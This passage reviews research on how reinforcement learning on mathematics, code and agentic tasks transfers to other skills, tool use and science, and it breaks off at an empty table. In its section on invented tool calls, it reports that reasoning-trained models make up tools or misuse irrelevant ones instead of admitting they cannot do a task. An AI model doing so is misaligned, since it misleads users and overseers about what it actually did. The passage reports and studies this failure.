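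Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared released models for mathematics, programming and questions about images with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (*k* = 1), but the base models caught up when *k* reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often and does not add new ones.

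A model that gets 128 tries at a numerical answer may guess it by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among the GSM8K school mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 of 25 had at least one attempt with sound reasoning. Guessing can't plausibly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that their trained models beat the base model at every *k* up to 32 on 90 AIME problems. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because 32 is near the low end of the range where Yue's base models began to catch up. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared it with its base model on AIME 2025. The trained model led by 22.6% to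 20.9% at *k* = 8, drew level at *k* = 16 and trailed by 46.7% to 53.3% at *k* = 256.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also argue that a fall in pass@256 does not show that a model learned nothing new. In a typical run, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 in a quadrillion. Pass@256 on that problem is then already almost 100%, so more training on it can't raise the score meaningfully. It can only narrow the kinds of solution the model tries, which may make the model fail other problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

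Only problems where all eight attempts fail have room to improve at *k* = 256, and standard GRPO ignores these silent groups. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so training pushed the model away from its failed approaches. When they trained only on these problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

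The full method modestly expanded the range of problems the model could solve. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30, and scored within half a percentage point of the base model on the other three tests.

It is hard to call any of these gains new, because a problem the base model never solved in testing may be one it solves rarely. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail 256 attempts in a row about 77% of the time. Yue and colleagues note that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need, and whether that many would be practical.

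Studies of what happens inside the models are also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, and scored how strongly each was linked to reasoning. Thirteen features scored near zero early in training and clearly above zero by the end, and the paper interprets them as reasoning behaviours that RLVR built from scratch. But a feature could also score near zero because the model had it and did not yet use it for reasoning, so this evidence does not establish that RLVR created these features.

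### Habits that work in many subjects

Checking results, abandoning failed approaches and splitting problems into parts are useful in mathematics, programming and many other tasks. If RLVR makes a model do these things more often, the model should improve at those other tasks too. *DeepSeek-R1* reported more checking and backtracking as training went on, but that alone does not show that these habits caused the gains.

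*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) offers more direct evidence. The researchers studied four habits (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal) in models playing Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small amount of fine-tuning instilled the habits in models that lacked them, and those models then improved substantially under reinforcement learning. Because the researchers changed the habits directly, they could describe them as a cause of the improvement. However, checking and backtracking are bound to help in a search puzzle like Countdown, and the paper does not show which habits matter for programming or writing.

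Reinforcement learning may also teach the model when to use habits it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the researchers steer it towards particular reasoning behaviours. For models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one. It was much worse at reproducing models that had learned by imitating a stronger system. This fits the elicitation account, in which training draws out behaviours the base model already has.

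*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared "thinking" models, which reason at length, with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The behaviours that had become most common in the thinking models were not the best predictors of a correct answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from a detected mistake two to three times as often as the instruction-tuned ones. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often and scored higher. This could help explain why practice at mathematics does so little for some specialist subjects.

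### Old skills in new combinations

A third possibility, between bringing out an old skill and learning an entirely new one, is that the model learns to combine skills it already has. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 11% of the time. If practice raises each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities in this way, by making the model better at subtasks it can already solve until it can complete chains of them that it could not complete before.

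*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied this question using an invented form of arithmetic, so that its 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on mathematics from pretraining. The numbers 0 to 10 had shuffled names, and sums wrapped around at 11, as hours do on a clock. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers used SFT to teach one model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to choose between the two at random.

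All three models got about 80% on problems of two to five steps. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The third reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem. The researchers never saw a new method appear. The model did get better at carrying out the methods it had, but only when the practice problems were harder than the ones used in supervised fine-tuning.

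Other experiments found more combination:

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model trained on Countdown went on to solve puzzles with more numbers, and with arrangements of operations that it had not met in training. It learned solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks before long, lopsided ones.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to the first is needed for the second. A 4-billion-parameter model then scored 69.4% on chains of three, against 40.3% after training on single problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model the figures were 80.4% and 70.1%.
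- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a model to write simulations of bouncing objects. On combinations of features that it had not practised together, such as a moving box with gravity, its success rate went from near zero to between 60% and 70%.

Transfer also has limits. In the simulation experiment, success stayed near zero on kinds of motion that needed a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same for mathematics problems that needed a new strategy. Models there also struggled to combine two skills they had practised separately, unless the skills were closely related and the model had practised them enough together. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes its better results to the fact that programmers can often join two working modules without a new line of reasoning. If so, skills may transfer unusually well in programming and tasks built from it.

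*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning built complex skills only in models that already had enough of the basic ones. Models that first learned the basic skills through SFT also did better on unfamiliar problems than models that had imitated full solutions to the complex task. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that when a basic skill was left out of SFT, reinforcement learning could restore it through problems that combined it with other skills, but not through practice on that skill alone.

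### Disturbing the model less

A third explanation is that reinforcement learning may leave a model's other abilities intact. A model that learns from its own attempts practises only sentences it was already fairly likely to write. Imitating another model's text pushes it towards wording it would seldom have chosen, which may disrupt unrelated abilities. Yue and colleagues checked the claim about learning from its own attempts on two AIME problems, and their base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers.

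Huan and colleagues measured how much training changed their 14-billion-parameter model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They ran the same questions through each copy before and after training, reduced the hidden states to the two directions of greatest variation, and measured how far the average position had moved. The distances have no meaningful units, but they can be compared with one another.

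| Training on mathematics | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT on long solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT on short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

The predicted probabilities for the next token also changed less after RLVR than after SFT. On mathematics questions, RLVR mostly changed the model's use of connecting words such as "But" and "So", while SFT changed many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task.

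The size of these shifts does not predict the damage in the case where the damage was greatest. On tasks that need little reasoning, the RLVR copy shifted almost as far as the copy trained on long solutions (36.9 against 38.2), yet the RLVR copy improved on those tasks and the other got much worse. The copy trained on short solutions shifted three times as far as the one trained on long solutions but scored higher, at 29.0% against 21.1%. A small shift also can't explain a gain by itself, since a model given no further training has no shift and no transfer.

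Huan and colleagues later claimed that on-policy training is the key to transfer, whatever the source of the signal. This fits the *DeepSeekMath* result that fresh samples beat old ones. If they are right, the choice of reward matters less than researchers had assumed.

An experiment on counterexamples suggests that the reward still matters a good deal. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, made false statements by deleting a condition from true theorems. They trained Qwen3-4B to find an example that broke each one, and a program checked the result. After SFT on 1,000 counterexamples, the model had learned to offer a counterexample to everything, and its rate of recognizing true theorems with the training prompt fell from 27% to zero.

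Zouak and colleagues then continued training two copies on-policy with GRPO. One copy earned a reward only for violating the theorem's conclusion. The other also earned partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions, and lost points for saying that no counterexample existed. Both copies found valid counterexamples for 50% of the held-out statements, but the first recognized 65% of true theorems and the second only 34%. The researchers attribute the difference to the partial credit, though the penalty may also have contributed.

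Yin and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. They trained two copies on the same questions from many subjects, one rewarded by an answer checker and the other by the preference model. Their mathematics scores were within 1.5 points of each other, but the copy trained with the preference model scored 12.7 points higher on chat quality. On-policy learning may limit the damage from training, but the reward still affects how a model behaves on tasks it did not practise.

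### Overlapping updates

The last explanation starts from the parameters themselves. Yang and colleagues ask what happens to a model's performance on domain B when it takes one small training step on domain A. Write θ for the parameters and η for the size of the step. The gradient *g*_A is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the training loss on A rises fastest. Training moves the opposite way, so the new parameters are θ − η*g*_A. For a small step, a first-order (straight-line) approximation gives

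loss_B(θ − η*g*_A) ≈ loss_B(θ) − η (*g*_A · *g*_B)

The dot product *g*_A · *g*_B multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on A also lowers the loss on B. With two parameters, *g*_A = (1, 2) and *g*_B = (2, 1) give a dot product of 4, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the loss on B by about 0.04. If *g*_B were (−2, 1), the dot product would be zero and practising A would not change the loss on B, while a *g*_B of (−2, −1) would make the dot product negative and the loss on B would rise.

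Comparing billions of numbers at every step would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues used the last four layers of the model and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. They kept a running average for each of their six domains and compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Practice on questions about tables had the most in common with practice in other domains, and its updates pointed partly the same way as those for simulation, science and logic. The updates for mathematics and code had negative cosines with those for nearly every other domain, and the most negative with each other. This broadly agrees with the results from Yang and colleagues' separately trained models, in which practice on tables raised simulation scores nearly three times as much as practice on mathematics did.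 The researchers suggest that pretraining has already saturated these models with mathematics and code, so further practice sharpens a specialized skill and has little in common with practice in other domains.

They also used this idea in a training program that chose which domain to practise next, partly by how well each domain's updates aligned with those of the others. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 33.9% accuracy over 14 tests, compared with 31.8% when the program chose domains at random and 32.1% when it considered only how fast the model was learning each domain. The gain is small, but it suggests that the alignment measure is informative.

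The account does not easily explain the best-supported result in this field, that mathematics and code practice help each other. If the updates were opposed, practice in one subject should worsen performance in the other. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own results. Their program gave mathematics less practice than random choice did, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.9% on MATH500, against 41.9% with random choice. They attribute this to a general improvement that the alignment measure does not detect.

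The formula could miss such an improvement for several reasons. It holds for a single small step, but training takes many steps and the gradients change along the way. It also predicts training loss rather than accuracy, and the cosines were small, at most about 0.15 in either direction. Finally, each model in the matrix trained for only about 31 steps (two passes over 1,000 questions, with 64 questions per step), so many of the gains may reflect early improvements in how the model presents its answers.

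### What to expect for skills the base model barely has

RLVR makes no progress on practice problems that the model always fails. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal proof of this limit. Transfer differs because the model never practises the target skill, so any improvement has to come through something that skill shares with the practised tasks.

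If practice at mathematics only brings out existing ability, it cannot add a skill that the base model lacks entirely. There can still be a great deal to bring out. On held-out competition problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the trained model's pass@1. Training could also improve a rare skill without anyone noticing. If it raised a success rate from 0.1% to 1%, the change would barely show up in a test with one attempt per task. But someone who could make 256 attempts and recognize a success would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, up from 23%.

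The recombination account allows much larger unexpected gains. A model might fail a complex task almost every time while being fairly good at each of its parts. Practice at mathematics or code could improve those parts, or the ability to chain them, and the complex skill could appear suddenly, as it did with the bouncing-object simulations. The same experiments suggest that success would stay near zero on a task needing an unfamiliar method. On this account, a developer would learn more by testing the base model on the components of a skill than on the whole task.

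By contrast, if training disturbs the model little, its other skills should change little, for better or worse. A model that learns on-policy should keep any traces of a skill from pretraining, while one that learns by imitation might lose them.

The gradient account can show overlap with a skill only once the model has begun to succeed at it. Yang and colleagues predict the effect on a skill using the gradient from attempts at that skill, and under GRPO that gradient is zero when every attempt fails. Their formula then predicts no effect from any kind of practice, however much the skills overlap.

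## Does it make models better at multi-step work with tools?

In the experiments published so far, practice at mathematics alone has done little for a model's use of tools. Practice at one kind of tool use can improve other kinds, at least in large models that trained on varied tasks. The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of transfer:

- From mathematics to agentic tasks, the evidence is weak. It consists of a few direct tests on small models, with mixed results.
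- From contest programming to real software work, the evidence is suggestive. Both skills have risen together from one generation of models to the next, but the published comparisons do not show that contest practice was the cause.
- From one agentic domain to another, the evidence is moderate. Small models that practise in one environment gain little elsewhere, while two studies of much larger models found gains on every outside test they report.

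### What agentic work adds

An agentic task requires a series of actions instead of one answer. To report a company's sales growth, for example, a model may have to find the right workbook, open it with the right command, notice that some cells hold formulas instead of numbers, calculate the growth, write the report and check it. A program called a harness describes the tools to the model, runs the model's commands and returns the results.

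Errors compound over many steps. If each of 35 steps has a 2% chance of an error that spoils the result, the model finishes correctly about 49% of the time (0.98^35). If it catches and repairs half of those errors, it finishes correctly about 70% of the time (0.99^35). Checking is therefore a large part of the skill. RLVR on mathematics encourages checking, but the model only has to reread its own reasoning, whereas an agent has to inspect the files, websites or programs it has changed.

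Long tasks are also harder to learn from, because a single reward for an attempt of 100,000 tokens carries little information about which steps mattered.

Researchers measure these skills with several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) | Choose the right function and fill in its arguments, sometimes over several turns |
| ALFWorld | Carry out household chores in a text simulation |
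| WebShop | Find and buy a product on a simulated shopping site |
| τ²-bench | Handle customers' requests for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in real software projects; Pro is harder and needs changes to several files |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete difficult jobs on a computer's command line |

### From mathematics to tools

*rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes one of the few direct tests. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 42,000 mathematics problems and could run Python code while solving them. Its score rose from 3.3% to 80.6% on the 2024 AIME and from 42.1% to 60.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. On BFCL, which tests function calling, its score fell from 63.1% to 60.8%.

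Before its reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model had learned from 165,000 examples of function calls. It could already format a call properly, so it had no room for the easy gains that raw models make. The mathematics training used only one tool, so the model never had to choose between tools. The function-calling score in *Magistral* was also flat after training on mathematics and code.

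Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 100 steps on competition mathematics. Its success rate in ALFWorld rose from 1.3% to 11.6%. In WebShop, its partial-credit score rose from 8.3% to 21.8%, but the model bought exactly the right product less than 1% of the time both before and after training.

Better formatting probably explains part of the gain in ALFWorld. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the raw model scored only 7.0% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would earn 25%. The same model scored 43.4% on that test in the experiment that compared mathematics with chat practice, so their setup probably rejected many readable answers. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model with only 3 billion parameters scores 13.2% in ALFWorld without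 any RLVR. Practice in ALFWorld itself raised that model to 91.8%.

Yuan and colleagues also added three puzzle games to the mathematics training. The success rate on ALFWorld was 16.1% when a solver program rewarded each move. It was 11.0% when the model got a reward only at the end of each game, which was no better than with mathematics alone.

There is better evidence that a model can use a familiar tool in a new subject. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a model trained only on mathematics with a code interpreter also used it effectively in other reasoning tasks. The science gain in *rStar2-Agent* may be another example, because the model could run Python during that test too. Neither result shows that the model could use unfamiliar tools.

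Larger models could settle the matter, but developers rarely publish tool-use scores from just before and just after the mathematics stage. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained a 106-billion-parameter base model with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on reasoning, programming and instruction following. It then scored 35.0% on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and 74.0% on the retail part of τ²-bench. The official release built on the same base model scored 35.9% and 80.7%. A further stage of practice with tools raised their model's scores to 42.8% and 83.8%. Without a score from before the reasoning stage, we can't tell whether that stage helped, but the model still improved a lot when it practised with tools directly.

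### Invented tool calls

Reasoning practice can also introduce a new kind of failure. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent tools, using requests that each required a particular tool and covering 296 tools in all. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it could not do the task. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the replies.

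The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which involve no tools. As its accuracy on mathematics rose, it also invented tools or misused irrelevant ones more and more often. Training on synthetic tool-use tasks had the same effect. The table shows how often models gave such replies, including some larger models in their ordinary and reasoning versions:

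| Model | No tool available (%) | Only an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| The same, after tool practice without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| The same, after tool practice with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1.0 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.4 | 21.3 |

Yin, Sha and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is the factor most closely tied to the increase, because the two runs with tool practice used the same data and rewards. But the run with reasoning also learned much more. Its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other run reached 0.28. Some of the extra invention could therefore come from more effective training of any kind.

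The choice of practice tasks may also explain this. Every synthetic task came with the tools needed to solve it, and every GSM8K problem has an answer, so training never rewarded the model for declining. Adding some impossible tasks to the training set would test this explanation.

After tool practice with reasoning, the model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by less than 3 points. A developer who looked only at those tests would have missed that the model was using tools it did not have. Telling it not to do this only cut the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest replies cut the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

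These results date from 2025, and the rates are much lower in the larger models. The DeepSeek and Kimi comparisons are also between released versions, which may differ in more than reasoning. *Brief Is Better* (2026) still reports that long reasoning can hurt function calling because the model invents functions or departs from the required output format.

*The Reasoning Trap* used only single-step requests, so the effect on long tasks is uncertain. A harness will normally return an error when a model calls a tool that does not exist, which gives the model a chance to recover. If the model also makes up the tool's output, it may never see an error.

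### From contest programming to software work

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compared several OpenAI models on contest problems and real software. On Codeforces, a contest site, GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, was rated 808, in the 11th percentile of competitors. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was rated 1258, o1 was rated 1673, and an early version of o3 was rated 2724, in the 99.8th percentile. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software, scores rose by 8.1 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview and by 22.8 points from o1 to o3.

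OpenAI concluded that better reasoning also helps with real software work. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show that contest practice was responsible. The models had different amounts of reinforcement learning, and the paper does not list their training tasks, which may have included software engineering. They also differed in tool experience because o1 had been trained to run code and o1-preview had not.

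The paper describes a model, o1-ioi, that could have provided a much better test. OpenAI built it by continuing to train o1 with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1673 to 1807 without any special method for choosing between answers. Comparing the software scores of o1 and o1-ioi would have isolated the effect of that extra training, but OpenAI discusses software results only for its general models.

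Results on a second software test, HackerRank Astra, give reason for caution. The test consists of 65 small projects, each with several files. Between o1-preview and o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, but the share of Astra projects completed at the first attempt rose by only 3 percentage points, to 63.9%, or about two more projects.

The paper is from February 2025, and developers have since moved towards training directly on software projects, which makes the effect of contest practice harder to isolate. In *Rufus-Air*, the programming stage raised the LiveCodeBench score from 68.6% to 75.9%. Chang and colleagues first report a SWE-bench Verified score two stages later. It was 65.6%, compared with 50.6% for the official release. By then the model had also imitated about 549,000 examples of coding agents at work, which are a likelier source of the advantage than contest problems.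 SWE-RL tested transfer in the opposite direction, from repairing software to other subjects.

### Between agentic domains in small models

Xi and colleagues trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in five environments and tested every copy in all of them. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a game) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table shows the change in percentage points from the starting model:

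| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, a copy gained 41.5 points in the environment it practised and 3.4 points in the others. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in the knowledge each environment needs and in the form of its observations and commands. Their BabyAI results fit this account. Every kind of practice raised the BabyAI score, and BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. A model there doesn't need to know the commands in advance, so a general habit of picking sensible actions may be enough.

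Training on one subject can reduce performance on another, even when the form of the task stays the same. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. Its success rate rose from 26.1% to 34.8% on held-out airline tasks but fell from 20.2% to 13.5% on telecoms tasks, which were not part of its training. The share of telecoms tasks it solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to zero.

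Training on a wider range of agentic tasks seems to help. *AgentRL* (2025) found that models trained on a single task transferred poorly to others, while a model trained on five tasks together improved clearly on the multi-turn part of BFCL and modestly on single-turn calls.

### From office work to software

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence that practice in one agentic domain can help in a very different one. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks modelled on professional work. The tasks covered 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsing, and none involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens.

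The base model rarely completed these tasks, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained it to imitate 3,000 of the best attempts that a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, made at the training tasks. They then ran one pass of reinforcement learning over the same tasks.

Each task had a list of criteria, such as ten conditions for the finished files, and the reward was normally the fraction met. Attempts that met less than half of the criteria also had a minimum reward based on effort, made up of 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An attempt that did all of this but met no criteria scored 0.40, the same as one that met four criteria out of ten.

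The researchers then tested the model on 40 held-out tasks of the same kind and on five outside benchmarks:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office and tool tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-bench | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL, version 4 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 |

Toolathlon is the weakest evidence of transfer among the outside tests, because the training tasks reused some of its tools. BFCL scores rose most on the agentic and multi-turn parts, by about 5 points each. They fell slightly on the part that tests for invented calls, as *The Reasoning Trap* would suggest.

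The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most informative because this training included no software tasks. The model solved about 42 more of the 731 problems. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors, so luck on individual problems is unlikely to explain it. The Terminal-Bench gain is much less certain. A later version of that test has 89 tasks, and at that size a rise of 2.8 points would be only two or three more tasks. The training also included work in a terminal, so part of the skill was not new.

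### What changed in the transcripts

Mehta and colleagues also compared the full record of each model's work on the 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that included a formal test of the code | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Retrieved information that the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of read-only look-ups | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Average lines added to the project | 415.5 | 111.7 |
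| Files changed that the accepted solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |

The trained model tested its code far more often, repeated itself less and made smaller changes. Testing was not part of the reward, and the office tasks did not involve software tests, so the model seems to have transferred a general habit of checking its work to a new setting. But much of the extra testing did not lead to a correct solution, since the share of runs with a formal test rose by about 36 percentage points while the success rate rose by only 6.

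The researchers found similar changes when they read individual attempts. In one office task, the base model had to build a library catalogue. It produced an incomplete file of 44 books, read the same file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two versions of the workbook and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors. In a software task that involved moving code, the base model checked only that the new functions were available, while the trained model also searched for parts of the program that still used the old ones. These examples came mainly from tasks that only the trained model solved, and an AI system helped to find them, so they illustrate the change but are weak evidence of its size.

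The study consists of one training run, so a second run might give different gains, and Mehta and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also did not test the model between SFT and reinforcement learning. The model may have learned Kimi K2.6's working habits, including running tests, from the 3,000 examples. Earlier studies found that imitation often harms untrained skills, but they used solutions to mathematics problems rather than records of an agent at work.

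The effort rule is another possible cause. It rewarded the model for using tools and finishing, which could raise scores on any benchmark where the base model tended to give up early. Mehta and colleagues did not run a comparison without the rule. A second and third pass over the same 363 tasks made performance worse, which suggests the benefit depends more on the variety of tasks than on the amount of practice.

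### Reinforcement learning alone

A follow-up in October 2026 removed the SFT stage. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model that was already good at programming, with one pass of reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. These were 1,000 changes to real software projects and 700 command-line jobs.

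The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the result passed, but it dropped to zero if a change to a project broke anything that had worked before. A change that passed 9 of 12 new checks scored 0.75 if it broke nothing. Partial credit lets the model learn from a group of attempts that all fail to finish the task, because some get further than others.

| Test | Number of tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
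|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (adding features to existing projects) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems over hours) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The pooled gain is statistically significant, including on the benchmarks released after the researchers collected the training tasks. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning alone can produce gains that carry over to a different harness and to much longer tasks. It is weaker evidence about transfer between domains, because the training and the tests were both coding work, and the training tasks had the same format as two of the benchmarks.

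The comparison has some weak points. The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from outside evaluators. When the researchers ran the base model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5% instead of 31.0%, so differences between test setups can shift scores by several points. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving four more tasks. Both Mehta studies come from Surge AI, which produces training tasks like these and has a commercial interest in showing that they transfer.

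Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that training taught the model to finish work carefully, since it already had most of the knowledge it needed. On DeepSWE, the base model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it wrote a working feature but put two functions in the wrong place, which made 16 of 137 tests fail. The trained model put them where the instructions required and passed every test. It also took fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98.

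That conclusion fits the elicitation account, but the evidence is incomplete. Each model attempted each task once, so the results do not show whether the base model would have succeeded with ten or a hundred attempts. The detailed comparisons again came from tasks that only the trained model solved.

### Effects of agentic practice on reasoning

Agentic practice does not seem to damage a model's reasoning. Rufus-Air scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME after its reasoning stage and 88.3% at the end of training, after three stages of tool use, while its science score rose from 73.5% to 75.6%. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning only on ALFWorld's household chores scored 53.4% on GPQA-Diamond, about 2 points above its starting score. A copy that learned the same chores by imitation lost 6.9 points.

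## Does it make models better at science, including hazardous biology?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics can raise a model's score on science exams, but not reliably. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, one 14-billion-parameter model gained 15 points on a graduate-level science test, while a 4-billion-parameter model in another experiment gained nothing. Scores on medical questions, which depend more on knowledge, mostly change little. Anthropic's frontier models score far above the average human expert on a virology test, but Anthropic has not published enough about their training to show how much of that skill came from transfer.

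### Recalling facts, reasoning and doing research

Scientific skill includes recalling facts, reasoning from them and carrying out investigations. To work out how long a sample of iodine-131 takes to fall to an eighth of its radioactivity, a model has to recall that the half-life is about eight days and reason that an eighth is three halvings, which makes about 24 days. A scientist who wants to know which isotope has contaminated a site also has to choose what to measure, run the instruments, notice faulty readings and decide when the evidence is good enough.

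Mathematics practice is most likely to help with scientific reasoning, which involves the same kind of calculation. It can't teach facts such as the half-life of iodine-131, which competition problems rarely mention. It might still help a model use facts it learned in pretraining, for example by training it to work through each answer option and rule out the wrong ones.

The case for transfer to research is weaker. Practice at mathematics could improve data analysis and encourage models to check their work, but it gives them no experience of noisy measurements, failed experiments or questions without a known answer. Most published tests are exams that mix recall with reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show which of the two improved.

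### Two results on the same science test

GPQA-Diamond is the hardest set of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test of biology, physics and chemistry. It has 198 multiple-choice questions, and guessing earns about 25%. Two of the experiments described earlier used it before and after RLVR on mathematics alone:

| Experiment | Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
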